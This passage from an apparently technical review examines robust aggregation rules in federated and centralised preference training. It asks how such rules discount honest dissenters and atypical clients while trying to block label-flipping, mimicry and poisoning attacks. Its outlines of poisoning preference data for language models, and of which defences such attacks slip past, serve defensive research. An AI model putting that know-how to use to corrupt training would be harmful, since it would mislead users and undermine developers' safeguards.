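| 3 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

At the start, the dissenter's update is as long as everyone else's. By the time $h$ reaches 2.2, it is nine times as long, although the dissenter has only repeated the same vote. If the server screened for unusually large updates, this user would look more suspicious each round.

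With the mean, training stops at $h = 2.2$, where the nine small pushes balance the one large one. There, $\sigma(h) = 0.9$, so the model's implied reward correctly predicts that 90% of these users prefer A. The median never stops pushing towards A, so the implied prediction approaches 100%, as it would without the tenth user.

Even under the mean, the model doesn't produce the dissenter's preferred answer a tenth of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Jiang and colleagues use in their experiments, reaching $h = 2.2$ multiplies the odds of A over B by $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The model will almost never produce B under either rule. The dissenter's vote matters more for how far the model moves, which also affects its answers to other prompts.

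Two equally large camps can cancel each other out completely. If two clients disagree about a single pair and both start from a shared reference model, their gradients are exactly opposite and average to zero. Jiang and colleagues describe two clients with opposite preferences whose gradients nearly cancel, so that the shared model stalls. They attribute the stall to the clients' different reference models and write that it disappears when both use the same one, but this is not true for a single disputed pair.

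### Topics that few people rate

Users can also lose their influence without disagreeing with anyone. Suppose 1,000 users train a shared model. Of these, 40 have a rare disease and rate answers about it, while the other 960 never ask about it. Assume that one parameter affects only these answers, and that each of the 40 patients proposes to raise it by 1 while everyone else sends 0.

The mean raises the parameter by 0.04. The median leaves it at 0 because the middle values are zeros. A trimmed mean that cuts 5% from each end removes the 50 highest values, including all 40 from the patients, and also returns 0. This happens in every round, so the model learns nothing from the patients' ratings. With 60 patients, ten of their values would remain after trimming. The trimmed mean would then be 10/900, or about 0.011, compared with a mean of 0.06. The median would stay at 0 until at least half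 of all users rated the topic.

A real parameter usually affects many topics, so the other users would send small values scattered around zero rather than exact zeros. If those values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the median is about 0.005 and the trimmed mean about 0.008. The patients then have some effect, but much less than under the mean, and it would barely grow even if they all proposed a change of 100.

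These patients have atypical data, but their preferences may be ordinary. The other 960 users might agree with all of their ratings if asked. But the server could receive the same pattern of 40 ones and 960 zeros if the 40 were employees of a company that sells a useless remedy, and they rated up every answer recommending it. Attacking a topic that nobody else rates is attractive because no honest votes oppose the attack, so an operator has good reason to want the protection that excludes the patients.

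### An unsolved problem in federated preference training

Jiang and colleagues call this an identifiability problem. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if different values would produce different data. A user's sincerity is not identifiable when an attacker's labels have the same distribution as an honest user's. They write that no existing method can handle the distrustful community and the attacker who spreads medical misinformation, because communities with different values break the similarity assumption.

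Their paper sets out a research agenda, and its experiments don't test this claim. They used a small language model with 16 million parameters, five simulated clients and 120 comparisons in total to study changing reference models and the effect of privacy noise. None of the clients was an attacker. The case for the claim is therefore theoretical, supported by the label-flipping example.

Jiang and colleagues suggest two partial defences. The server could compare updates with those of a few trusted "anchor" clients, or check whether a client's preferences would change the model's behaviour on prompts where everyone agrees what is safe. The second check would catch an attacker who damages the model indiscriminately but miss one who flips labels only on disputed questions. They acknowledge that neither defence solves the identifiability problem, although both make attacks harder.

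A longer-term proposal is to assume that honest clients' preferences all lie within a fixed distance of a shared starting point, and to treat any client outside that distance as an attacker. This brings back the similarity assumption, but for preferences instead of gradients. Whoever sets the distance would decide which sincere opinions count. An honest community just beyond the limit would lose its vote, while an attacker who stayed within it would keep theirs.

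### The same choice when one developer holds all the labels

Collecting all the comparisons in one place doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the contrarian's labels already match the attacker's before anyone computes an update. Developers of centralised systems therefore face the same choice, and some of their methods treat the contrarian more harshly than a median does.

One approach reverses the dissenter's votes. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate how reliable each worker is while learning the rewards. They assume that worker $s$ prefers item $w$ to item $l$ with probability

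$$\sigma\big(\beta_s (r_w - r_l)\big)$$

where $\beta_s$ is the worker's reliability, a separate quantity from the $\beta$ in DPO. A reliability of 1 describes an ideal worker, 0 someone who chooses at random and −1 an "adversarial" worker. But −1 also gives exactly the formula for a sincere worker whose rewards are the opposite of everyone else's. When the method fits the rewards, it multiplies each vote by the worker's reliability, so a vote from someone at −1 counts against the item they chose. A sincere lover of long answers would help to make the answers shorter.

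Reversal makes sense for the main task on which Shejole and colleagues tested the method. Workers looked at photographs of two faces and said which person was older, and their answers could be checked against the people's actual ages. Someone who is nearly always wrong about this still provides useful information, because their reversed answers are nearly always right. There is no such record for tastes, and the comparisons alone can't show which camp is adversarial, because changing the sign of every reward and every reliability leaves all the predicted probabilities the same.

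*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) faced this problem with labels for safe and unsafe chatbot messages. The method sorts messages into two groups based on who labelled them alike, but it can't tell from the labels which group is safe. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was, reasoning that a decent chatbot produces mostly safe messages and that "trust has to be put somewhere". The method worked well in simulations even when 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. Those simulations had a correct label for every message, so they don't show what would happen to people who sincerely disagree about what is offensive.

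Another approach is to remove suspicious users entirely. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta on the same kind of safety labels. They trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the remaining labels, and discarded all data from users who disagreed with its predictions too often. When half of the users were trolls who flipped 80% of their labels, this cut the final classifier's error rate from 31% to 23%. Removing individual suspicious labels from the remaining users as well cut it to 12%. When there were no trolls, removing users raised the error rate from 4% to 6%. The honest users in this test all gave the correct labels, so it did not measure the effect of removing sincere dissenters. Meta's report on its public chatbot, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), announced plans to filter users' feedback with methods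 of this kind.

A gentler method keeps the minority's labels but gives them less weight. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, developed a version of DPO for image generators that does this deliberately. They recognise that a minority label can be a mistake or a legitimate taste. For one pair of images, they asked 25 people which was better, and 18 chose one image while 7 chose the other. Their method, Adaptive-DPO, nevertheless treats both kinds of label alike. It gives each label a score $u$ that rises when the model's predictions contradict the label and when those predictions vary between stages of training. It then multiplies the label's weight in the loss by

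$$W = \frac{1}{1 + k_1 u}$$

For the smaller of the two image generators, $k_1$ is 10, so a score of 0.1 halves a label's weight and a score of 0.9 reduces it to a tenth. The idea is that a model learns the majority's pattern first, so a label that keeps contradicting the model probably comes from a minority.

To test Adaptive-DPO, the researchers flipped some of the labels at random and treated the flipped ones as minority preferences. Ju and colleagues had simulated trolls the same way. With 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 0.00 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of how much people like an image, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34. On the original labels, the scores were 0.16 and 0.43.

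Randomly flipped labels resemble careless mistakes more than a consistent taste, and Zhang and colleagues note that real minority labels are distributed differently. They also measured success with automatic scorers that estimate general preference or visual appeal. A method that suppresses unusual tastes should do well on such scorers, which don't measure whether the 7 of 25 people like the new images less. The results are good evidence that the method produces images with broader appeal, but they don't show that the discarded preferences were errors.

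### Odd labels that are not preferences

Down-weighting is better justified when the label doesn't reflect any preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels are like this. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on a reward learned from people's choices.) They looked for people who had rated the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person had rated "Hello" and its friendly, routine reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

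The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real opinion in 25 cases, had made up a judgement on the spot in another 14, and had a genuine but unsettled view in only one. Giving such ratings full weight would not help people with unusual preferences.

Filtering out inconsistent people can still change whose values the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer each of 150 prompts, chosen to include many that people disagree about. They counted someone as inconsistent if their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, varied widely compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13 points higher out of 100.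 A developer who keeps only consistent raters therefore gets a stricter model.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Their detailed results suggest a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five people, using only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Using only the inconsistent half changed it on 11 prompts. Together that makes 28 prompts, or just under 19%, so the 18.6% figure probably combines the two. Even 11% is a substantial change from what looks like routine data cleaning.

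Their measure can also count a firm opinion as inconsistency. Someone may think it very harmful to explain how to find a stranger's home address but harmless to explain how to delete one's own browsing history. Both prompts concern privacy, so this person's ratings vary widely within the theme, even though they might give the same ratings every time. The filter doesn't appear to exclude any social group disproportionately, since age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. But *PluriHarms* found that traits such as education and experience of toxic content help explain who disagrees about harm. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether their filter would improve a reward model.

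Asking people the same question twice is a better test of whether they have a preference than measuring their distance from the majority. Suppose eight users consistently vote for short answers and their updates change some parameter by 1. A ninth clicks at random, so their votes largely cancel and their update is about 0. A tenth consistently votes for long answers and sends −1. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end discards the tenth user and one of the majority but keeps the random clicker, giving 0.875. If the questions were repeated, the random clicker's answers would change, while the user who likes long answers would answer the same way again. Repeating questions would not catch an attacker who flips every label, because that attacker's answers are just as consistent.

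## Experiments in which honest clients were rejected or discounted

Researchers running an experiment know which clients are honest, unlike the operator of a real system, so they can count how often an aggregation rule rejects honest clients. Few have done so. Most report only the final model's accuracy under attack, which can stay high even when some clients lose their influence on the model. The studies that did look at individual clients used images, news articles or medical records, so they concern atypical data. There is less evidence on unusual preferences, and it comes mainly from film ratings and judgements of offensive language.

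### Rare digits and no attackers

Karimireddy and colleagues tested several aggregation rules with no attackers present. The clients were learning to recognise handwritten digits, and each digit was about half as common as the one before it, so the most common had roughly 500 times as many images as the rarest. The researchers sorted the images by digit and divided them in that order into equal pieces, one for each client (20 clients according to the paper's main text, 24 according to its appendix). About half of the clients therefore had only the most common digit, while two or three clients held nearly all the images of the seven rarest.

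The table shows the percentage of test images that the final model classified correctly:

| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

Scores of 80% to 90% are worse than they look because the test images were as unevenly distributed as the training images. The two most common digits made up about 75% of the test images, and the three most common about 88%. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the models trained with Krum and the two medians had learned only the two or three most common digits. Such a model would score about 30% at best on a test with equal numbers of each digit.

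The clients with the seven rarest digits had only about an eighth of the total weight in the mean, but over 4,500 training steps that was enough for the model to learn those digits. This is probably because clients send smaller updates once the model handles their digits well, so the rare digits gradually make up more of the mean. A median stays close to the many small updates from clients whose digits the model already handles well, so the few large updates have little effect.

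Centred clipping lost nothing, but this result may make it look better than it is. The clipping radius was 10, and if most updates were shorter than that, the server was in effect taking the plain mean.

### Honest clients with unfamiliar photographs

In the digit experiment, the rules ignored clients who held rare examples of a known kind. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) studied clients who held kinds of images missing from the main dataset, and asked whether defences that keep out an attacker with unusual images also keep out honest clients who have them.

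The main dataset was CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. The researchers divided it among 200 clients, ten of whom took part in each round. They gave ten honest clients some photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, correctly labelled as planes. CIFAR-10 has a class for planes but no photographs of Southwest planes. An attacker held similar photographs with a false label.

Krum never selected the attacker or any of the ten honest clients. If it had selected all 200 clients equally often, one in 20 selected updates would have come from those ten.

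Multi-Krum accepted some updates from the ten honest clients with unusual data, but only in rounds where the server drew several of them together. This fits how the rule works, because a client with unusual data needs close neighbours to score well. With ten such clients among 200, the server would draw two or more in only about 8% of rounds.

In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues measured how rejection affects the client. They divided CIFAR-10 evenly and at random among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client also received 588 photographs of planes from another airline, WOW, again with correct labels. Each client's share of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images was about 556, so slightly more than half of this client's images were of WOW planes, which no other client had.

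To measure fairness, the researchers used the accuracy-parity ratio:

$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data, and $p_{\max}$ is its highest. The ratio is 1 if the model is equally accurate for every client and 0 if it gets all of some client's data wrong. If accuracy ranges from 60% to 80% across clients, the ratio is 0.75.

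Krum stopped the attack but also rejected the client with the extra photographs, so the model was poor at recognising WOW's planes and the ratio was low. With no defence, the ratio was higher, but the attack succeeded.

Krum ignores 89 of the 90 clients in each round. Most of them lose nothing, because the selected client has much the same images as they do. The less a client resembles the selected one, the more its exclusion matters, and only the client with the WOW photographs could teach the model something that the others could not.

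Wang and colleagues also tried a defence that does not single out any client, in which the server added random noise to the combined update. As the noise increased, accuracy fell on CIFAR-10 as a whole, but it fell further on the Southwest planes. Accuracy can therefore fall most on rare kinds of image even when the server treats every update the same way, presumably because the model has fewer of them to learn from.

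### Screening out the clients whom the model serves worst

Some federated methods give more weight to clients for whom the model works badly. In q-fair federated learning, for example, each client multiplies its update by $F^q$, where $F$ is the model's loss (its error) on that client's data and $q$ sets the strength of the correction. With $q = 1$, a client with three times the loss has a multiplier three times as large. A server that screens out unusually large updates will therefore tend to remove the clients the method is meant to help.

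Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, counted how often filters rejected honest updates. In each round, ten honest clients and four attackers sent updates, and the server could reject four. The experiments used three image datasets and one of news articles, with seven kinds of attack. Among the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss, a filter based on update size rejected 22% to 36%, depending on the dataset. Under the attack that was worst for the clients who sent them, it rejected 70% to 92%.

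A server that must reject four of 14 updates will always make some mistakes, so it is useful to compare the rejection rate for the worst-served fifth with the rate for honest clients in general. On CIFAR-10, the filter caught 63% of the attackers' updates, or about 2.5 of the four. If it used all four rejections, it also rejected about 1.5 updates from the ten honest clients, a rate of about 15%. The rate for the worst-served fifth was 35%, more than twice as high. On every dataset, the filter also caught no attackers under at least one attack, so every update it rejected in those cases came from an honest client.

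Sun and colleagues' own method, which needs a small set of trusted, labelled examples, rejected at most 10% of the highest-loss honest updates. They used it to test what happens when the server assumes too many attackers. In one set of runs on handwritten digits, they lowered the true number of attackers from four to zero while the server still assumed four. Accuracy stayed stable, but the server rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers, and the share of honest clients' weight that survived screening fell from 84% to 61% in the worst case.

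In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the trimmed mean, overestimating the number of attackers lowered accuracy by up to 22 percentage points, a drop that an operator could notice. Here the rejections did not show up in the accuracy, so an operator would have had to check who was being rejected.

The clients in this experiment agreed on the right label, but a filter based on update size would probably also reject a dissenter late in DPO training, when that user's updates are larger than everyone else's.

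### Hospitals far from the consensus

Researchers created the differences between clients in these experiments by dividing up a dataset, but a November 2026 audit by Malkani used differences that already existed between medical institutions. The audit covers 54,214 training runs with eight aggregation rules on three datasets. The datasets cover heart disease at four hospitals, breast cancer survival in six regions, and images of skin lesions from six centres.

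Malkani measured each hospital's relative influence, which is its actual weight in the combined update divided by its nominal share. For example, a hospital with a nominal share of one quarter and an actual weight of one eighth has a relative influence of 0.5. When updates are combined by taking the median, a hospital's actual weight depends on how many parameters take their value from that hospital.

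On the heart data, all the robust rules discounted the smallest hospital, in Switzerland, which had 30 patients in the training data and sent the most distant updates. In the runs below, every hospital was honest, but the server defended against one attacker. Accuracy is the percentage of patients whose diagnosis the model predicted correctly.

| Rule | Average accuracy | Worst hospital's accuracy | Swiss relative influence |
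|---|---|---|---|
| *Equal weight per hospital* | | | |
| Plain mean | 70.9 | 66.6 | 1 |
| Median (same as trimmed mean here) | 72.8 | 69.8 | 0.49 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 65.8 | 0.66 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 70.7 | 0.64 |
| *Weight by number of patients* | | | |
| Plain mean | 74.3 | 63.0 | 1 |
| Median | 73.8 | 58.8 | 0.00 |
| Trimmed mean | 74.3 | 65.4 | 0.53 |
| Geometric median | 74.5 | 63.4 | 0.13 |
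| Centred clipping | 74.7 | 61.6 | 0.49 |

With equal weights, discounting the Swiss hospital did no visible harm. The median raised average accuracy by about two points and the worst hospital's accuracy by about three, and centred clipping did slightly better. The worst hospital's accuracy under the median was 69.8%, so accuracy for the Swiss patients averaged at least that, although the test data include only 16 of them. One possible reason discounting did no visible harm is that equal weighting nominally gave Switzerland a quarter of the influence, though it had only 6% of the patients. Its relative influence of 0.49 reduced that quarter to about 12%, still twice its share of the patients.

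When hospitals were weighted by their number of patients, the median took no parameter values from Switzerland, and it would have taken none whatever that hospital had sent. The four hospitals hold 40.9%, 35.4%, 17.5% and 6.2% of the patients, and Switzerland is the smallest. A weighted median takes the value at which the running total of the weights, counted from the lowest value up, passes 50%. Any two of the three larger hospitals together hold more than half the weight, but none of them does when combined with Switzerland alone, so the result is always the middle value of the three larger hospitals. Compared with the weighted mean, the weighted median lowered the average by only half a point, but the worst-served hospital lost more than four.

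In the skin-image experiment, robust rules reduced the largest centre's influence and increased the smallest's. The largest centre held 53.4% of the training images and sent updates far from the rest. With equal weights, the median cut its relative influence to 0.48 and the geometric median to 0.43. The smallest centre, with 1.9% of the images, sent updates closer to the consensus and received more than 1.5 times its nominal share. Accuracy on its own patients rose from 76.6% under the plain mean to 91.3% under the geometric median.

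Across the three datasets, a hospital's distance from the consensus predicted its influence better than its size did. With equal weights, the rank correlation between distance and influence was negative for both medians, the trimmed mean and centred clipping, ranging from −0.49 to −1.00. The correlation between size and influence was positive on the heart data and negative on the other two datasets. Each correlation is based on only four or six institutions, so the consistently negative sign for distance is more informative than the exact values.

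Some robust rules lowered accuracy on the skin images. Balanced accuracy, which counts each type of lesion equally however rare it is, was 49.6% with the plain mean, 49.4% with centred clipping, 44.3% with the median and 23.2% with Krum. On the cancer data, Krum selected Canada, the smallest region (40 patients), more than four times as often as it would have under equal selection. It never selected the South, which had 156 patients.

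Weighting by size caused a different problem on the skin images. Because one centre held more than half of the data, its update was always the weighted median, and the other five had practically no influence even with no attackers. For one of those five, accuracy on its own patients fell from 74.3% under the weighted mean to 43.1% under the weighted median. When Malkani removed any one of the five from training, accuracy on that centre's patients fell by no more than 0.7 points, so they gained almost nothing by taking part.

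These findings suggest that size alone may not protect a community of users with unusual preferences. If each community counts as one client, a large one can lose influence to several small ones that happen to agree. If communities are weighted by size, one with more than half of the data can leave the others with no influence.

### The cost of losing an honest hospital

When a large hospital attacks, the model gets worse both because the hospital sends harmful updates and because it no longer contributes honest data. Malkani separated these effects by training the model again without that hospital. The accuracy lost in this leave-out run comes from the missing data, and any further loss when the hospital attacks comes from the attack. The remaining hospitals process the same batches in nearly all of these runs, so chance differences in training don't affect the comparison.

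The table shows the changes in percentage points when the largest institution attacks:

| Rule | Heart: missing data | Heart: attack | Skin: missing data | Skin: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −8.2 | −7.2 | −10.6 | −8.5 |
| Median | −19.1 | +0.3 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| Geometric median | −15.0 | −1.4 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
| Centred clipping | −19.0 | −1.2 | −10.4 | −2.9 |
| Median, weighted by size | −4.5 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −25.1 |

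With equal weights, the robust rules blocked most of the attack, and most of the loss came from having one fewer honest hospital. Malkani argues that an operator who sees only the total loss might blame a defence that is working.

The same figures also show the harm done when the server completely excludes an honest hospital and the others can't learn from its data. On the heart data, with the median, excluding an honest Cleveland, the largest hospital, was about as harmful as letting it attack. The other hospitals lost 19.1 points when it was excluded and 18.8 when it attacked. The rules usually discount a hospital rather than exclude it, so the loss from complete exclusion is an upper limit on the harm this mistake does in practice.

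Accuracy can fall even more for the excluded hospital's own patients. When Malkani tested the leave-out models on them, it fell by up to 34.4 points on the heart data and 42.0 points on the skin images.

On the skin images, Multi-Krum was configured for one attacker, so it always dropped one centre. When all six centres were honest, it raised a false alarm by dropping the fourth largest every time. When the largest centre attacked, Multi-Krum dropped the attacker and kept the fourth largest. The model then scored 2.0 points higher than in the leave-out run, where Multi-Krum had only five honest centres and still dropped one.

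An attack can also harm an honest hospital more under a robust rule than under a plain mean. Malkani tested an attack that keeps the attacker's values within the normal spread of honest updates. On the heart data, it lowered the worst-served hospital's accuracy by 0.3 points under the mean and by 9.5 points under the median.

All these models were simple, with a single layer of adjustable weights, and there were four or six hospitals. Malkani leaves repeating the audit with language models to future work.

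### Film tastes and contested labels

The closest test on real preferences comes from recommender systems. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *FedAttack*, trained film recommenders on MovieLens-1M, which contains about a million ratings of 3,416 films by 6,040 users. Each user was a client, and the model had to predict which film the user would rate next. People choose films according to their tastes, so the clients had different preferences, although nobody compared two options directly.

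In tests with 5% of the clients attacking, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum could reduce accuracy more than some attacks did on a server with no defence. Multi-Krum and a limit on the length of updates did little harm. *A Survey on Federated Recommendation Systems* (2023) likewise concludes that most robust rules greatly degrade federated recommendation systems. It adds that users' interests vary so widely that their updates usually differ a lot, making attackers harder to detect.

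Part of the explanation is probably that each user rates so few films. The average user in MovieLens-1M rated about 5% of them, and each training step combined updates from 16 users, so on average fewer than one of the 16 had rated any particular film. Training also uses some randomly chosen films that the user has not rated, so a few more users send changes for each film, but for most films the majority still send zero. As with the rare disease, the median is then zero, and the model learns nothing about the film in that step.

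Wu and colleagues also plotted the clients' updates during training and found many outliers, most of them from honest users. A server that discards outliers will therefore mostly discard honest users. Because 95% of the users were honest, however, the plot doesn't show that an honest user was more likely than an attacker to be an outlier. The researchers warn that the discarded users may get worse recommendations, but they measured accuracy only for honest users as a whole, so it is unknown whether people with unusual tastes lost more accuracy than others.

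Judgements about offensive language come closer to disputed values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which three people labelled each social media post, focusing on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive posts. When there are two options, the majority label is also the median, since the median of 0, 1 and 1 is 1. The study found that models trained on majority labels are overconfident on the posts where confidence is least justified. With three labels per post, it could not distinguish a real difference in values from a misreading. It suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models may have the same problem.

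Experiments on federated preference training have so far left out either the attackers or the robust rule. For example, *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* gave half of the clients comparisons about which answer was more helpful and the other half comparisons about which was less harmful, but included no attackers. Nobody appears to have put attackers and honest clients with unusual preferences into the same preference-training run and counted whose updates a robust rule discards.

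The rules should treat outliers in preference data as they do in image data, because the server processes the numbers in the same way whatever they represent. The effect on accuracy may differ, however. A model can learn rare digits without getting worse at common ones, but if a minority wants the opposite answer to the same question, including the minority's data makes the result slightly worse for the majority. A fair test would have to measure how well the model predicts each client's own choices, as the accuracy-parity ratio does for images.

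In the largest version of the half-and-half experiment, the server draws ten of 100 clients in each round, so the two camps would be exactly balanced in only about a quarter of rounds. A testable prediction is that in the other rounds, a server that used the median would favor whichever camp had more clients present, as long as the members of each camp sent similar updates. The advantage would then shift between equal camps from round to round. If the camps had 80 and 20 members, the smaller one would have a majority in only about one round in 250.

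## Why the updates alone cannot always separate the two

A better aggregation rule could avoid some of the rejections in these experiments, but no rule that uses only the updates can avoid all of them. When honest clients disagree, the same updates can have two explanations, with different clients honest in each, and no answer is right under both.

### One set of updates with two explanations

Suppose 100 clients each send an update for a single parameter. Ninety send −Δ and ten send +Δ, where Δ is some positive number. The operator knows that up to ten clients may be attackers, but not which ones. Two explanations fit these updates:

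- The ten clients at +Δ are attackers. The honest clients are the 90 at −Δ, so the honest average is −Δ.
- The ten clients at +Δ are sincere, and ten of the 90 at −Δ are attackers. The honest clients are then 80 at −Δ and ten at +Δ, and their average is

$$\frac{80 \times (-\Delta) + 10 \times \Delta}{90} \approx -0.778\,\Delta$$

The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. (A rule that involves chance gives each answer with the same probability in both cases.) The two averages are 0.222Δ apart. The answer halfway between them, −0.889Δ, is wrong by 0.111Δ in both cases, and any other answer is further from one of the two averages, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.111Δ.

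The usual robust rules, including the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median, Krum, and a trimmed mean set for ten attackers, all return −Δ rather than the halfway point. That is exactly right if the ten are attackers and wrong by 0.222Δ if they are sincere. The plain mean returns −0.8Δ, which is wrong by 0.2Δ if the ten are attackers and by 0.022Δ if they are sincere. The mean's error stays this small only because the attackers here send nothing larger than Δ.

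The argument barely depends on attackers voting with the majority, a scenario that may seem far-fetched. If all 100 clients are honest, the right answer is their average, −0.8Δ. If the ten clients at +Δ are attackers, the right answer is −Δ, which is 0.2Δ away. The updates are the same in both cases, so any rule must be wrong by at least 0.1Δ in one of them.

Attackers can also gain from agreeing with honest clients. No server can filter out attackers who copy an honest client's update exactly, and Karimireddy and colleagues found that this "mimic" attack badly damages several robust rules when clients hold different data:

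| Rule | Clients with similar data | Clients with different digits | Different digits, with bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.20 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 90.36 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.80 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
| Geometric median | 92.92 | 78.93 | 91.17 |
| Centred clipping | 93.16 | 91.53 | 92.56 |

The figures are percentages of handwritten digits that the final model classified correctly, so the result concerns atypical data. Five of the 25 clients were attackers who all copied the same honest client. Under the plain mean, this raised the weight of that client's update from 5% (one of 20 honest updates) to 24% (six of 25 updates), which did little harm. The median and Krum did worse because the copies made one client's data look like the consensus. Bucketing, which here grouped updates into random pairs, helped because it mixed the copies with other clients'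 updates.

### From averages to trained models

The example with 100 clients is a case of a general theorem. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, consider $N$ users, of whom $f$ may send anything, and updates that are vectors of length at most $\Delta$. They prove that no rule can guarantee

$$\big\|\text{answer} - \bar{x}_H\big\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{f^2}{2(N-f)^2}\,\Delta^2$$

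for all such updates and every possible set $H$ of $N-f$ honest users, where $\bar{x}_H$ is the honest average. The proof places $N-f$ users at one point and $f$ at the opposite point, then compares the two explanations as above. The averages differ by $2f\Delta/(N-f)$, so one of the errors must be at least half of that:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{f}{N-f}\,\Delta$$

This is slightly stronger than the theorem as stated. With ten attackers among 100 users, the proof gives 0.111Δ, while the theorem gives 0.079Δ.

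The theorem's limit on finding averages also applies to training. Suppose each client has a preferred value for a parameter, and the client's loss is the squared distance from that value. The total loss is then lowest at the average of the preferred values. A training method that always found the best model for the honest clients would therefore always find the average of their preferred values, which the theorem rules out.

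Karimireddy and colleagues proved a similar limit for training itself. In the worst case, the final model's error is at least proportional to the share of attackers times the heterogeneity of the honest clients. This limit holds no matter how long training lasts or how many gradients the clients compute.

More data from each user reduces the differences between honest users' updates that are due to chance, but not those due to disagreement. When all honest users draw their data from the same distribution, chance is the only source of these differences. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that in this case, enough data lets a server learn safely as long as most users are honest.

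In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) mathematically separate the error due to noise from the error due to heterogeneity. The noise arises because clients normally compute each gradient from a small random batch of their data. If each client instead sends a running average of its recent gradients, the lasting error due to this noise disappears. The error due to heterogeneity remains, and they prove that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

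### Why disagreement lowers the breakdown point

The breakdown point is the fraction of Byzantine clients at which no guarantee on the result is possible. When honest clients are alike, it is one half, because attackers who make up half of the clients can pass as the honest ones. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* that some kinds of heterogeneity make the breakdown point much lower.

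Their result depends on a measure of heterogeneity called $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. Let $L_i$ be the loss of client $i$, let $L_H$ be the average loss of the honest clients, and let $h$ be the number of honest clients. The honest clients satisfy the condition if, for every setting $\theta$ of the parameters,

$$\frac{1}{h}\sum_{i \in H}\big\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\big\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\big\|^2$$

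The left side measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ. At the best shared model, the average gradient is zero, so only $G^2$ remains on the right. $G$ therefore limits how much the honest clients' gradients can still differ at that model. $B$ allows them to differ more when the average gradient is larger, as happens when some clients' gradients are much larger than others'.

In the earlier comparison of responses A and B, training with the mean stopped when each of the nine majority users contributed 0.1 and the dissenter −0.9, in units of $\beta$. The average squared difference at that point is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81)/10 = 0.09, so this disagreement makes $G$ at least $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ in those units.

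Allouah and colleagues consider honest losses whose average is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least some amount $\mu$. No algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

Below this breakdown point, the honest clients' average loss can still exceed its minimum, in the worst case, by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n - (2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

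The table shows the breakdown point for three values of $B$, and the middle fraction of the error bound for 100 clients:

| $B$ | Breakdown point | Fraction with 10 attackers | Fraction with 16 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.143 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 0.25 | 4 |

With $B = 2$, six more attackers multiply the unavoidable error by 16, and a seventeenth attacker removes every guarantee.

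The 100 clients at −Δ and +Δ fit the case $B = 0$. If each client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value, then $\mu = 1$, and $G^2$ is about 0.395Δ² when the ten are sincere. The bound is then 0.0062Δ², which is exactly the extra loss from missing the honest average by 0.111Δ, so the formula can't be improved for this example.

Ruan and colleagues connect the limit to the robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which measures how far a rule's output can be from the honest average. The unavoidable error from heterogeneity is proportional to $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. The smallest possible coefficient is $f/(n-2f)$, and substituting it gives the same fraction as in Allouah and colleagues' bound. A rule with a larger coefficient has a larger error and loses its guarantee at a smaller share of attackers.

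### A topic with few honest voices

$B$ could plausibly be large when few people rate a topic. Allouah and colleagues' proof uses two groups of $f$ clients whose strong preferences conflict, and a large remainder with only a weak preference. Either small group could be the attackers. The weaker the remainder's preference, the less it helps the server decide which group to follow.

The rare disease example fits this pattern. If the 40 patients each send a gradient of 1 for some parameter and the other 960 honest users send zero, the average is 0.04 and the average squared difference from it is 0.0384. That is 24 times the square of the average, so $B^2 = 24$ and the breakdown point is 1/26, or 3.8%.

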